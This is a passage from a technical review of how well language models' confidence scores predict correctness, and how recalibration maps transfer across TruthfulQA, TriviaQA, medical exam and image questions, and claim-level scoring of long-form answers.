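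Brier scores look better on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA only because TruthfulQA's base rate is so low. The best TruthfulQA score, 0.091, is only 0.003 better than the constant prediction's. On TriviaQA, the best and worst scores differ by 0.059.

Ranking is clearly worse on TruthfulQA. Every baseline's AUROC is 0.11 to 0.22 lower there, except for the two slopes, which rank answers backwards on both datasets. With only 86 accepted answers, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03. The drop is too large for that error to explain, but the order of the better methods on TruthfulQA is uncertain.

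Strict grading could explain much of this fall. Suppose half the answers were right and the grader accepted only a fifth of those, regardless of their confidence scores. Then 44% of the rejected answers would be right, and a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as about 0.67. Xu and colleagues don't state their grading rule for TruthfulQA, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

The contrast also looks less severe across the other seven models tested. TRACE+ had an average AUROC of 0.76 on TruthfulQA and 0.81 on TriviaQA, and for Qwen2-57B and Qwen3-32B it ranked TruthfulQA answers better than TriviaQA answers. However, TRACE+ uses answer length as a feature, and removing it hurt the average results more than removing any other feature. If the grader tends to reject long sentences, some of the apparent skill at predicting correctness comes from predicting the grader's bias against length.

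### Maps fitted on other datasets

Xu and colleagues also fitted TRACE+ on three of their datasets and tested it on the fourth. This raised the Brier score only from 0.160 to 0.169 on TriviaQA, but from 0.091 to 0.212 on TruthfulQA, more than twice the constant's score. AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.659, about the same as with a local fit, so the transferred scores ranked the answers about as well as before, but they were typically about 0.35 away from the right level.

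Yeh and colleagues report that their method, which rewords answers to express calibrated confidence, transfers successfully to TruthfulQA. Three language models first rate how confident the original wording sounds. The method then passes a confidence score through a Platt map, looks up phrases that convey the new level, such as "probably", and has another model rewrite the answer with them. The same three models rate the new wording, and Yeh and colleagues compare those ratings with whether the answers are correct.

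The map's input score can be the perceived confidence of the wording, token probability, or agreement among samples. The table gives the percentage reduction in ECE for each, in that order, averaged over five models. It uses a version of ECE that also accounts for how much the ratings vary.

| Map fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 38.1 / 46.8 / 49.8 | 20.7 / 38.5 / 30.8 | 12.2 / 37.5 / 33.7 |
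| SQuAD 2.0 | 21.9 / 23.5 / 30.1 | 43.4 / 50.6 / 58.7 | 35.0 / 61.4 / 49.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 21.9 / 60.2 / 62.3 | 47.2 / 48.6 / 56.9 | 39.6 / 42.3 / 45.0 |

Every map helps on TruthfulQA, and with token probability or agreement, the map from SQuAD 2.0 does better than the local one. (The figures for TruthfulQA maps on MMLU are less certain, because they imply a different starting error from the other figures in that column.)

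Differences in base rates, the share of answers that are correct, can reconcile these results with the failed transfer of TRACE+. In the experiments by Yeh and colleagues, accuracy was 0.564 on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.493 on TruthfulQA, so assigning every TruthfulQA answer a confidence of 0.564 would overstate accuracy by only 0.07. Accuracy on MMLU was 0.719, and the maps fitted on it help least. Xu and colleagues took a map fitted on datasets with much higher accuracy and applied it to TruthfulQA, where the base rate was 0.105.

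ECE on TruthfulQA was also easy to reduce. The original answers rarely contained hedges, and the raters had instructions to score unhedged statements near 100, so perceived confidence averaged 0.83. Almost any map that lowers perceived confidence toward 0.5 reduces ECE. Ranking improved much less. With agreement as the input, AUROC rose from 0.610 for the original wording to 0.664 after rewriting.

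Yeh and colleagues say outside maps succeed because a dataset with little overconfidence provides too little signal for fitting its own map. That doesn't fit TruthfulQA well, since overconfidence there is large. The rewriting step may partly explain why outside maps work on TruthfulQA. Averaged over all three datasets, a local Platt map for token probability had an ECE of 0.085 before rewriting and about 0.16 afterward. If the rewritten answers sound more confident than intended, a map that lowers scores too far could cancel some of that error. Yeh and colleagues also fitted each map on the first 30% of a dataset instead of a random sample, so the local map for TruthfulQA may have been fitted on an unrepresentative mix of its 38 categories.

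### Calibration training on HotpotQA

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, changed the model itself. They trained three models on HotpotQA to state better confidence and then tested them on other datasets, including TruthfulQA. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model gives to stating a confidence of $i$ percent, and let $y$ be the grade of its answer. The training loss is

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

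If the answer is wrong and the model puts 90% probability on "80" and 10% on "20", the loss is $0.9 \times 0.64 + 0.1 \times 0.04 = 0.58$. As with RLCR's squared penalty, the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. But ConfTuner computes the loss from the token probabilities and doesn't need reinforcement learning.

Li and colleagues compared ConfTuner with two earlier training methods, using HotpotQA as the training data for all three. SaySelf takes its target confidence from agreement among samples, and LACIE takes it from a model's judgment. All figures are ECE for stated confidence.

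| Model and dataset | Original | LACIE | SaySelf | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 0.480 | 0.295 | 0.336 | 0.041 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.190 | 0.140 | 0.219 | 0.039 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.377 | 0.439 | 0.325 | 0.196 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.631 | 0.552 | 0.540 | 0.421 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.430 | 0.406 | 0.402 | 0.355 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.479 | 0.442 | 0.451 | 0.348 |
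| Ministral-8B, HotpotQA | 0.677 | 0.563 | 0.554 | 0.103 |
| Ministral-8B, TriviaQA | 0.372 | 0.250 | 0.367 | 0.174 |
| Ministral-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.575 | 0.422 | 0.544 | 0.272 |

ConfTuner reduces the error on TruthfulQA for all three models, by 48%, 27% and 53%, so training on short entity answers helps on these questions. For Llama, though, the remaining error is five times as high as on TriviaQA, and LACIE makes the original model worse.

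The other two models improve at least as much on TruthfulQA as on TriviaQA. Ministral's error falls by 53% on both datasets, and Qwen's falls by more on TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues also report better AUROC across their datasets, so the gain probably doesn't come only from lowering confidence overall. Still, much of the improvement in ECE could come from models learning that they are often wrong on a hard dataset.

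### Separating the possible causes

The grading rule has the clearest effect, because the reported base rates differ far more than the models do.

| Study | Model | Share of answers accepted | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-3 | 58% | People; "No comment" is accepted |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-3, same answers | 21% | People; answers must also be informative |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.5% | Rule not stated |
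| Abbasli and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | About 99%, inferred from the Brier score | Rule not stated |
| Yeh and colleagues | Average of five models | 49% | A language model; abstentions form a separate category |

Xu and colleagues used the same model and questions as Abbasli and colleagues, but their base rates are near opposite ends of the scale. Differences in prompts are unlikely to explain the gap, and the 6–7% disagreement over reference answers is far too small to explain it. A recalibration map fitted to one set of grades would be useless for the other, even though a user would see similar answers.

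The effect of misconceptions on accuracy is also fairly clear. Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make ordinary trivia questions of the same form. Larger models did better on these matched controls but generally worse on the original questions. Accuracy also fell with size on the multiple-choice version, so the problem doesn't depend on writing sentences. But these experiments measured only accuracy, and the four calibration studies didn't use the controls, so we can't tell from them how much of the calibration error comes from misconceptions. Fitting a recalibration map on the controls and testing it on the original questions would isolate the effect of misconceptions much better than moving from TriviaQA to TruthfulQA.

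There is less evidence that sentence-length answers cause the problem. Yeh and colleagues asked for a full answer of at most one sentence on both SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, and the gap between agreement and accuracy was nearly the same on both. The requested form was roughly constant, but the subject matter differed and the model had a passage to read on only one of them. TruthfulQA responses can also be only slightly longer than responses to a short-answer dataset. Abbasli and colleagues extracted an average of four to six claims from each TruthfulQA response and three to five from each TriviaQA response. Comparing the multiple-choice and free-text versions of TruthfulQA would test the effect of answer form while keeping the same misconceptions.

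Sample size matters mostly for small differences. If 400 test answers are spread evenly over ten bins and half are right, even perfectly calibrated scores will have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance, which is too small to explain an error of 0.2 or 0.3. Having too few accepted or too few rejected answers is a more serious problem. Xu and colleagues fitted their recalibration maps on 35% of the questions, which would include only about 30 accepted answers.

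Training data could affect TruthfulQA results in two directions. The benchmark relies on models having seen the misconceptions in training, and *HalluLens* notes that these falsehoods are frequent in training data. Models may also have seen the test itself, since its questions and reference answers have been public since 2021. A model that had memorized the true answers would be right more often, and a recalibration map fitted on harder questions would then make it underconfident. None of the four calibration studies separates memorization from real knowledge. Doing so would require new questions about misconceptions that the model hasn't seen in a test.

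## What happens in medical question answering

Researchers can use medical exam questions to change the form of an answer while keeping the question the same, by showing or hiding the answer options. Few calibration studies make this comparison, and "medical question answering" covers four quite different tasks.

| Form of answer | How the answer gets its grade | Evidence about confidence |
|---|---|---|
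| One option from a list | A program compares it with the answer key | Most of the evidence, including text and image questions |
| Short free-text diagnosis or treatment | A physician or a language model compares it with a reference | Raw scores from older models |
| Short answer about an image, without options | A language model or a measure of word overlap compares it with a reference | Raw scores, calibration training and one test of recalibration |
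| Long advice to a patient | Clinicians or a language model check its claims | Tests of the grading, without confidence scores |

Multiple-choice results can't substitute for free-text results, because the model is shown the possible answers and the grader doesn't have to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. There are few results from before and after recalibration on free-text medical answers. Only one of the studies used for this table fits a recalibration map to such answers, and its answers are short.

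### Examination questions with answer options

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) compared confidence scores for ten open models on 1,810 four-option examination questions. Of these, 870 came from six common specialties, such as cardiology and pediatrics, and 940 from five less common ones, such as occupational therapy. Each model wrote a response containing the letter of its chosen option, and only the letter counted toward accuracy.

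Researchers tested average token probability, the likelihood of the whole response, the model's stated confidence, and semantic entropy over ten sampled responses. Semantic entropy had the best overall combination of calibration and discrimination. Most scores taken from a single response did poorly on both.

The setup helps semantic entropy in a way that free text wouldn't. Testoni and Calixto grouped the samples by answer option, so they needed no semantic-equivalence judge and could get at most four clusters. The token-based scores covered the whole response, so the wording of the explanation affected them even though the grade depended only on the option letter. Testoni and Calixto cite such format differences as a reason for not applying temperature scaling, and their main comparison uses raw scores.

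They also sorted the questions into six types: diagnosis, treatment, diagnostic tests, definitions, procedures and other. They compared models on each type using only semantic entropy, so we don't know whether it beats the other confidence scores on every type. The models' ranking depended heavily on the measure. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, had the best discrimination on all six types despite low accuracy and poor calibration. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a biomedical model, had the highest accuracy on procedure questions (71.5%) but the worst calibration and discrimination on them.

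Similar reversals occur within specialties. In pediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was right more often than Llama-3.1-70B (88.6% compared with 84.8%), but Llama was better calibrated. Some of these rankings may not be stable. When Testoni and Calixto repeated the sampling with more randomness, Llama-3.2-3B fell from first to third of the ten models by AUROC.

For two reasoning models, they also tried to predict whether an answer was correct from three features of the reasoning trace: its length, the number of self-directed questions, and the number of times "Wait" appears. They fitted a linear regression to graded answers from 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The table covers the common specialties, and each cell gives ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

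| Confidence score | DeepSeek-R1-70B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.168 / 0.142 / 0.661 | 0.159 / 0.143 / 0.735 |
| Likelihood of the whole response | 0.097 / 0.116 / 0.686 | 0.128 / 0.140 / 0.773 |
| Regression on the three features | 0.014 / 0.095 / 0.793 | 0.039 / 0.116 / 0.769 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.051 / 0.088 / 0.837 | 0.065 / 0.088 / 0.861 |

The regression has the lowest ECE, but it is the only score fitted to graded answers to similar questions. Semantic entropy has a better Brier score and AUROC without that fitting. Both models answer about 85% of these questions correctly, so a constant confidence of 0.85 would have a Brier score of about 0.13. Average token probability has a worse Brier score than that for both models.

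### What changes when the options disappear

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on the same 2,576 examination questions with and without the answer options. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. Every model lost at least about 24 percentage points, and the two medically specialized models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points.

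Nananukul and Kejriwal didn't measure confidence, but the fall in accuracy limits how well a transferred recalibration map could work. If a map fitted with the options still gave a mean confidence of 0.82 without them, ECE would be at least 0.31. Raw scores might fall without the options, since samples could spread over more answers, but they would have to fall as much as accuracy does for the map to stay calibrated.

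Lucky guesses explain only part of the loss. If the models knew the answers to 50.9% of the questions and guessed blindly among four options on the rest, they would score about 63% with the options. That leaves about 19 points of the loss unexplained. Some of this probably comes from recognizing the right option or ruling out wrong ones, and some may come from grading.

In one examination question that Testoni and Calixto reproduce, a tall young man has sudden, ripping chest pain that spreads to his back, which suggests a tear in the wall of the aorta. The question asks which of four heart murmurs a doctor would most likely find. Without the list, a model could reasonably answer that a chest X-ray would show widening of the mediastinum, the space between the lungs. This is a typical sign of the condition, but it could be graded as wrong because the reference answer is one of the four murmurs.

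Nananukul and Kejriwal used Claude Sonnet 5 to decide whether each free-text answer matched the reference. An independent expert agreed with 49 of 50 of the model's verdicts, though some of the 50 came from a separate task about reconstructing hidden questions. This is good evidence that the model can tell whether two pieces of text match, but weaker evidence that every answer that doesn't match the reference is medically wrong.

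Human graders can accept correct answers that the reference leaves out. In an earlier study of free-text diagnoses and treatments, which Testoni and Calixto build on, physicians accepted any answer they considered as correct and as specific as the reference. Agreement among 15 sampled answers generally predicted correctness better than token probability or stated confidence did. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old, but the results are still useful because they concern free text.

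The researchers measured agreement in two ways. They averaged the similarity of the samples' embeddings, and they had GPT-4 find the most common answer and count the samples that agreed with it. The embedding score's best AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4's counts, but nearly all its values lay between 0.8 and 1. A hospital would need its own graded cases to recalibrate this score before using it as a probability. GPT-4's counts were closer to the actual accuracy, so they were the better choice for someone without such cases.

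The researchers recommended recalibrating the embedding score but didn't test a map for doing so. Nearly all the scores discriminated better on diagnosis questions than on treatment questions. The researchers suggested that a treatment question often has several partly correct answers but only one "best" choice, which would make both agreement and grades harder to interpret.

### Recalibration on free-text answers about images

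Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested recalibration on free-text medical answers in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*. They asked vision-language models, which take an image along with text, about X-rays and other scans. Some questions were closed, with a limited set of answers such as yes or no, and others were open, with no options given. A language model graded the answers.

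They pooled three datasets, divided the answers into five parts, and fitted each map on some parts and tested it on others. The table shows the calibration error of stated confidence, averaged over models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The last two rows use bins with equal numbers of answers.

| Questions and measure | Raw | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, ECE | 0.243 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
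| Open, ECE | 0.419 | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Closed, equal-sized bins | 0.243 | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| Open, equal-sized bins | 0.418 | 0.100 | 0.096 |

Before recalibration, calibration error is much larger on open questions, but afterwards the difference almost disappears. So free text alone doesn't prevent a recalibration map from working when the fitting and test answers come from the same pool. The remaining error is more than twice as large when measured with bins that hold equal numbers of answers. Some of this increase may come from chance differences between bins, because stated confidences repeat a few values and these bins have to split answers with the same score.

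Platt scaling didn't change how answers ranked by confidence, because a positive slope preserves their order. On open questions, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.710 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.614 for InternVL3-8B before and after scaling. On closed questions, InternVL3-8B had an AUROC of only 0.522, so a well-fitted map could do little more than give every answer a confidence equal to the overall share of correct answers. To improve the ranking, Byun and colleagues added a measure of whether the answer depended on the image. Across all eight models, this raised the AUROC of stated confidence on open questions by about 10 points.

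The result probably applies more to short entity answers than to medical explanations. The questions ask about things like the type of scan, the organ or the abnormality, and the answer is often a single name. The answers in each test also came from the same pool as the fitting set, so we don't know whether the maps would work at another hospital or on another kind of question.

### Open and closed questions about images

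The larger raw error on open questions doesn't necessarily mean that models judge their free-text answers less well. In *CARE*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied calibration training to a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. They measured confidence as the average token probability of the answer and graded open answers by how much of the reference each one contained. The table gives accuracy, then ECE, for the original model and the fully trained one.

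| Dataset | Open, original | Closed, original | Open, trained | Closed, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 0.483 / 0.485 | 0.658 / 0.341 | 0.620 / 0.363 | 0.658 / 0.323 |
| SLAKE | 0.513 / 0.456 | 0.690 / 0.287 | 0.881 / 0.112 | 0.779 / 0.209 |
| PathVQA | 0.150 / 0.823 | 0.664 / 0.326 | 0.421 / 0.561 | 0.863 / 0.121 |

In every cell, accuracy and ECE add up to between 0.96 and 1. This would happen if the model gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1, before and after training. ECE would then be roughly the error rate, and it would fall whenever the model became more accurate, even if its confidence scores did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. These figures therefore show little sign of better calibration beyond the gain in accuracy, although Du and colleagues credit their calibration reward with aligning confidence and accuracy.

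The same arithmetic explains the gap in ECE between open and closed questions. Before training, open questions have the larger ECE because the model gets more of them wrong. After training, the model is more accurate on SLAKE's open questions than on its closed ones, and the closed ones have the larger ECE.

### Low ECE from bunched scores

Confidence scores can also reach a low ECE by staying close to the average accuracy on one dataset. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) found this in questions about medical images with answer options. The paper compared its own calibration training with several other methods, including SteerConf, which prompts a model to answer with different degrees of caution and combines the results. Each cell gives ECE and then AUROC for MedGemma-4B.

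| Dataset | Accuracy with SteerConf | SteerConf | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 69.6% | 0.050 / 0.693 | 0.184 / 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 46.2% | 0.302 / 0.615 | 0.097 / 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% | 0.487 / 0.501 | 0.184 / 0.514 |

On OmniMedVQA, SteerConf has a much lower ECE than the trained model but is much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Senoglu and colleagues explain that SteerConf's scores cluster near the dataset's mean accuracy. On the harder datasets, the cluster barely moves, even though accuracy falls by 46 points across the three datasets. If nearly all of SteerConf's calibration error is overconfidence, its mean confidence is between about 0.7 and 0.76 on all three.

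Calibration training is less affected by the change in difficulty, but on MedXpertQA its scores still rank answers no better than chance. Its Brier score there is 0.257, worse than the roughly 0.18 that a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would give. Its AUROC is high on OmniMedVQA, but that dataset is the least demanding test of the method because the training used it.

### Changes of style, specialty and dataset

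When a confidence score works worse on a new medical dataset, the style, subject and construction of the questions have usually all changed together. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) aims to separate the effects of these changes. It tests linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict, in this case, whether a proposed answer to a medical question is correct.

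The main test used 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. Mishra and colleagues paired each question with its right answer and one of the wrong options. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, a clinical note and casual internet language. They trained probes for four open models on the textbook version. On new questions in the same style, mean AUROC was 0.775.

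| What changed | Mean loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Register | 0.10 |
| Dataset: medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Dataset: MedMCQA, from Indian entrance examinations | 0.21 |

Clinical notes lowered AUROC more than the other two new registers did. Training on all four registers recovered 0.06 of AUROC on average, so part of the loss came from a lack of suitable training examples.

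On MedMCQA, AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.60, so a recalibration map has almost no ranking to use. Rewriting 100 of the questions in the style of MedQA barely changed it (0.559 compared with 0.561). Changes in specialty and register were also too small to explain the drop, so Mishra and colleagues suspect it comes from how the examiners wrote the wrong options. If so, the probe depends partly on features of a particular exam, and free-text answers have no such options.

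They also tested the probes on 84 questions that the public had posted online. AUROC was 0.695 and 0.680 for the two larger models but 0.606 and 0.542 for the smaller ones. The test was small, and the probes still scored proposed answers rather than answers the models had written.

Recalibration within MedQA reduced the probes' mean ECE from 0.341 to 0.135 with Platt scaling and to 0.234 with isotonic regression. Each recalibration map had only 100 answers for fitting and 100 for testing. With so few test answers, even perfectly calibrated scores spread over ten bins would have an ECE of roughly 0.1 by chance, so Platt scaling may have worked better than 0.135 suggests. But exactly half of the proposed answers were right, so assigning a confidence of 0.5 to every answer would have given an ECE of zero.

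### Doses and other details that decide the grade

A small difference between two medical answers can matter more than everything they have in common. Suppose a parent asks how to treat a fever in a child who weighs 20 kg. Two sampled answers both attribute the fever to a viral infection and recommend ibuprofen. One gives the dose as 10 mg per kilogram, which is 200 mg for this child, and the other gives it as 400 mg, which is twice as much.

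A semantic-equivalence judge that looks for the same diagnosis and drug would put both answers in one cluster, which raises the confidence score. A judge that compares the numbers as written would separate them, but it would also separate "10 mg per kilogram" from "200 mg", which are the same dose for this child. To get both cases right, the judge has to multiply the per-kilogram dose by the child's weight.

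Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, describe the same difficulty in checking a claim against medical literature. In their example, the claim is that "adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours", and the passage gives a dose of 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The checker has to assume a body weight to decide whether the passage supports the claim. For a 60 kg adult, the range is 300–600 mg, so the claim fits. For a 20 kg child, it is 100–200 mg, so the same claim would be wrong.

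Huang, Dai and colleagues tested automatic checking on MedExpert, a set of 540 long answers about mental health and prenatal care in which clinicians had marked false statements. A program split each answer into claims and retrieved ten medical passages for each claim. A language model, the verifier, then labeled each claim supported, refuted, lacking evidence or ambiguous. The figures below are for GPT-5.4 as the verifier with the best of four retrieval methods, on a subset that five clinicians had double-checked.

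| Verdicts that count as an error | Share of clinicians' errors found | Share of flagged cases that were errors |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 25.6% | 56.4% |
| Refuted or lacking evidence | 41.9% | 46.8% |
| Refuted, lacking evidence or ambiguous | 55.8% | 47.1% |

The system misses about three-quarters of the errors under the first rule. Under the last rule, it finds more than half, but most of what it flags is not an error according to the clinicians. A few of these false alarms could be real errors that the clinicians missed. On SciFact, a set of expert-written scientific claims, the first rule found 81.4% of the errors.

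Huang, Dai and colleagues built a two-stage taxonomy to find out where the checking fails. They started with a list of error types based on their work with clinicians and had a language model look for further patterns. Claude Opus 4.7 then applied the final categories, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample.

| Stage | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Retrieving passages | The passage concerns another drug or condition, or a different group of patients. Its source is weak. It mentions the topic without confirming or contradicting the claim. The text has been cut in the wrong place. |
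| Reaching a verdict | The verifier overlooks a relevant passage, misreads one, or draws a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. It is too confident or too cautious. Its verdict conflicts with its reasoning, or it relies on information outside the passages. |

Retrieval seems to be the weaker stage. Even with the best method, only 14.5% of the passages were good in every respect. The usual problems were that passages covered the wrong patient group or didn't directly support or contradict the claim. By contrast, 89% of GPT-5.4's reasoning traces had no errors. Searching the web instead of the fixed medical collection found fewer of the clinicians' errors, between 15% and 17%. Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer made no real difference.

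A verifier's overall score can also be misleading. Mistral Small 3 found 34.9% of errors and GPT-5.4 found 25.6%, but only 64% of Mistral's reasoning traces were sound. Huang, Dai and colleagues attribute most of Mistral's advantage to lucky guesses.

They didn't study the confidence of the models that wrote the answers, but their results matter for recalibrating it. A verifier that finds 25.6% of the errors accepts the other 74.4%, so $f$ in the grading-error formula is 0.744. Suppose 80% of the claims in a set of medical answers are true, and the verifier accepts all of those along with 74.4% of the false ones. It would mark about 95% of the claims as true, and a recalibration map fitted to these grades would produce confidence that is too high on average.

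## Calibrating long-form answers claim by claim

Suppose a model writes a biography with ten independent claims, each 90% likely to be true. On average, 90% of the claims are true, but the chance that every claim is true is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. Recalibration can make a single score for the text match either number, but that score can't show which claim is wrong.

Suppose a second biography has nine claims that are each 97% likely to be true and a tenth, about a prize, that is only 27% likely to be true. The expected share of true claims is again 90%, so both texts could get the same overall score. But in the second, 73% of the expected errors are in the claim about the prize, and a reader with a score for each claim would know to check it.

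Like a short answer, each claim in a long-form answer is either true or false, so it can be given the yes-or-no grade that recalibration needs. In principle, the procedure for short answers then works on long ones too, one claim at a time.

### The procedure and the error in each step

1. A language model splits the text into self-contained claims.
2. A checker compares each claim with evidence and grades it 1 or 0.
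3. Some method gives each claim a confidence score.
4. Researchers fit a recalibration map on the claims from some texts and test it on the claims from others.

The way an answer is split into claims affects the base rate of correct claims. "She won the Turner Prize in 1998" could be one claim or three: she won a prize, the prize was the Turner Prize, and she won it in 1998. If only the year is wrong, accuracy is 0 under the first split and 0.67 under the second. A recalibration map fitted with one splitter may therefore be wrong for another. The splitter can also miss a claim or attach a pronoun to the wrong person.

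Checking adds grading errors, which can be severe. The medical verifier, for example, missed about three-quarters of the clinicians' errors. Checking is easier for entities with a Wikipedia page. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, GPT-4o split the texts into claims and checked them using Wikipedia and Google Search. The researchers compared its work with their own on 30 samples and found an error rate of 6.4%, which includes missing claims, excessive splitting and wrong verdicts.

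It is harder to score confidence in a claim than in a name, because the step that splits an answer into claims usually rewords them. The token probabilities belong to the original sentence, which may contain several claims. Most methods therefore ask the model about each claim or look for the claim in other sampled texts, and both approaches have the same weaknesses here as on short answers.

Fitting and testing add a less visible problem, which is that claims from the same text are not independent. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of the biography is wrong at once. Let $N$ be the number of texts, $M$ the number of claims in each, and $\rho$ the correlation between the grades of two claims from the same text. For estimating average accuracy, the claims are worth only as much as

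$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{MN}{1 + (M-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 500 biographies of 30 claims each and a correlation of 0.2, the 15,000 claims are worth about 2,200. The fitting and test sets should also contain different texts, because otherwise the test partly measures how well the map fits biographies it has already seen.

Dependence between claims also makes it unreliable to multiply their scores to get the probability that a whole text is right. If the ten claims in the opening example were always either all true or all false, that probability would be 0.9, not the 0.35 that multiplication gives.

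Pooling claims from many texts can hide a score's main weakness, which is that it can't separate true claims from false ones within a text. Suppose a model writes one biography of a famous person, with nine true claims out of ten, and one of an obscure person, with five out of ten. It gives a confidence of 0.9 to every claim in the first and 0.5 to every claim in the second. Over all 20 claims, ECE is zero and AUROC is 0.74, yet within each biography all the scores are tied. These scores measure how hard the subject is, as do those of the classifier that uses only the question.

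### Raw scores for claims

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* covers the first three steps but does not fit a recalibration map, because the researchers wanted to compare raw scores. They tested seven open models on three sets of prompts. Bios has prompts for biographies of 500 people, LongFact has 1,140 questions on 38 topics, and WildHallu has prompts about 7,917 entities that came up in people's conversations with chatbots.

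One of the scores is the share of 20 other sampled texts that support a claim. This avoids clustering whole texts by meaning, which tends to put every long answer in its own cluster. A variant leaves out texts that don't mention the subject of the claim. If six texts support a claim, two contradict it and twelve don't mention its subject, the basic score is 0.30 and the variant is 0.75. The table gives ECE and then AUROC over claims for Llama-3-8B.

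| Confidence score | Bios | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples that support the claim | 0.100 / 0.831 | 0.085 / 0.773 | 0.111 / 0.820 |
| The same, leaving out silent samples | 0.374 / 0.642 | 0.126 / 0.585 | 0.219 / 0.654 |
| Stated rating from 0 to 10 | 0.268 / 0.711 | 0.035 / 0.669 | 0.053 / 0.798 |
| Probability of "true", claim alone | 0.326 / 0.745 | 0.143 / 0.698 | 0.192 / 0.793 |
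| Probability of "true", with the topic | 0.355 / 0.745 | 0.119 / 0.744 | 0.125 / 0.835 |

Leaving out the samples that don't mention a claim makes the confidence estimates much worse. An invented detail is probably more often missing from the other samples than contradicted by them, so its absence is useful evidence. But counting absence against a claim also lowers confidence in true but minor details, which a model may mention in one biography and skip in the next.

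The researchers mainly found that models which look well calibrated over whole texts are less well calibrated over individual claims. To score a text, they averaged its claim scores and compared the average with the share of its claims that were true. For the three smaller models, ECE was higher over claims than over texts in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Mistral-7B's biographies, for example, the probability of "true" with the topic had an ECE of 0.248 over claims and 0.083 over texts.

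Some of this gap comes from averaging. Suppose a text has two claims, each 70% likely to be true, with confidence scores of 0.9 and 0.5. The average score, 0.7, is right for the text, but each claim score is off by 0.2. A low text-level ECE can therefore hide errors in the claim scores. The gap isn't evidence that model confidence is less accurate for single claims than for whole texts.

Scoring each claim first gives a better confidence score for the whole text. Semantic entropy measured over entire biographies written by Llama-3-8B had an ECE of 0.374 and a rank correlation of 0.42 with the share of true claims. Averaging the support for each claim gave an ECE of 0.056 and a correlation of 0.80.

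They also combined scores, using graded claims from a validation set to choose the weights, which is as close as the study comes to recalibration. Let $A$ and $B$ be two scores for the same claim, such as sample support and the stated rating. One of their two new methods shifts the weight $\alpha$ according to how much the scores disagree, which works out to

$$\alpha A + (1-\alpha)B - \gamma(A-B)^2.$$

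The last term can only lower the score. With $\gamma = 0.1$, it lowers a claim's score by 0.036 when the two scores are 0.9 and 0.3. On Llama's biographies, where raw scores were too high, this method had an ECE of 0.041, compared with 0.109 for a plain weighted average. Its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.852 compared with 0.844. On LongFact, where overconfidence was lower, the two methods had almost the same ECE. So graded claims can help correct claim scores, but the experiment compared two particular formulas and did not test Platt scaling or isotonic regression.

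A recalibration map for claims may also need to account for where each claim appears in the text. When the researchers cut each text into five parts, confidence from direct questions fell from beginning to end, while support from other samples was lowest in the middle. They suggest that openings and conclusions are general statements that recur in every sample. A general statement and a specific date could then have the same support but different accuracy.

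The study also used the scores to decide which biographies to withhold. Withholding the least confident 10% raised the average share of true claims from 0.475 to 0.528 for Llama and from 0.403 to 0.465 for Mistral. These gains look too large, since even if the withheld tenth of Mistral's biographies had contained no true claims, the average would have risen only to 0.448, assuming that every biography counts equally.

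### Training a model to score its sentences

Sampling 20 extra texts and checking every claim against them is slow. *LoVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence as it generates the answer. It scores whole sentences to avoid splitting them into claims. A sentence can be partly true, so its correctness is again a matter of degree.

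They tried reinforcement learning and preference optimization. In reinforcement learning, each sentence earns a reward based on the logarithmic rule from Rewarding Doubt, with the sentence's factuality grade in place of 1 or 0. In preference optimization, the model trains on two copies of the same text, one with scores that match the grades and one with random wrong scores, and learns to prefer the first.

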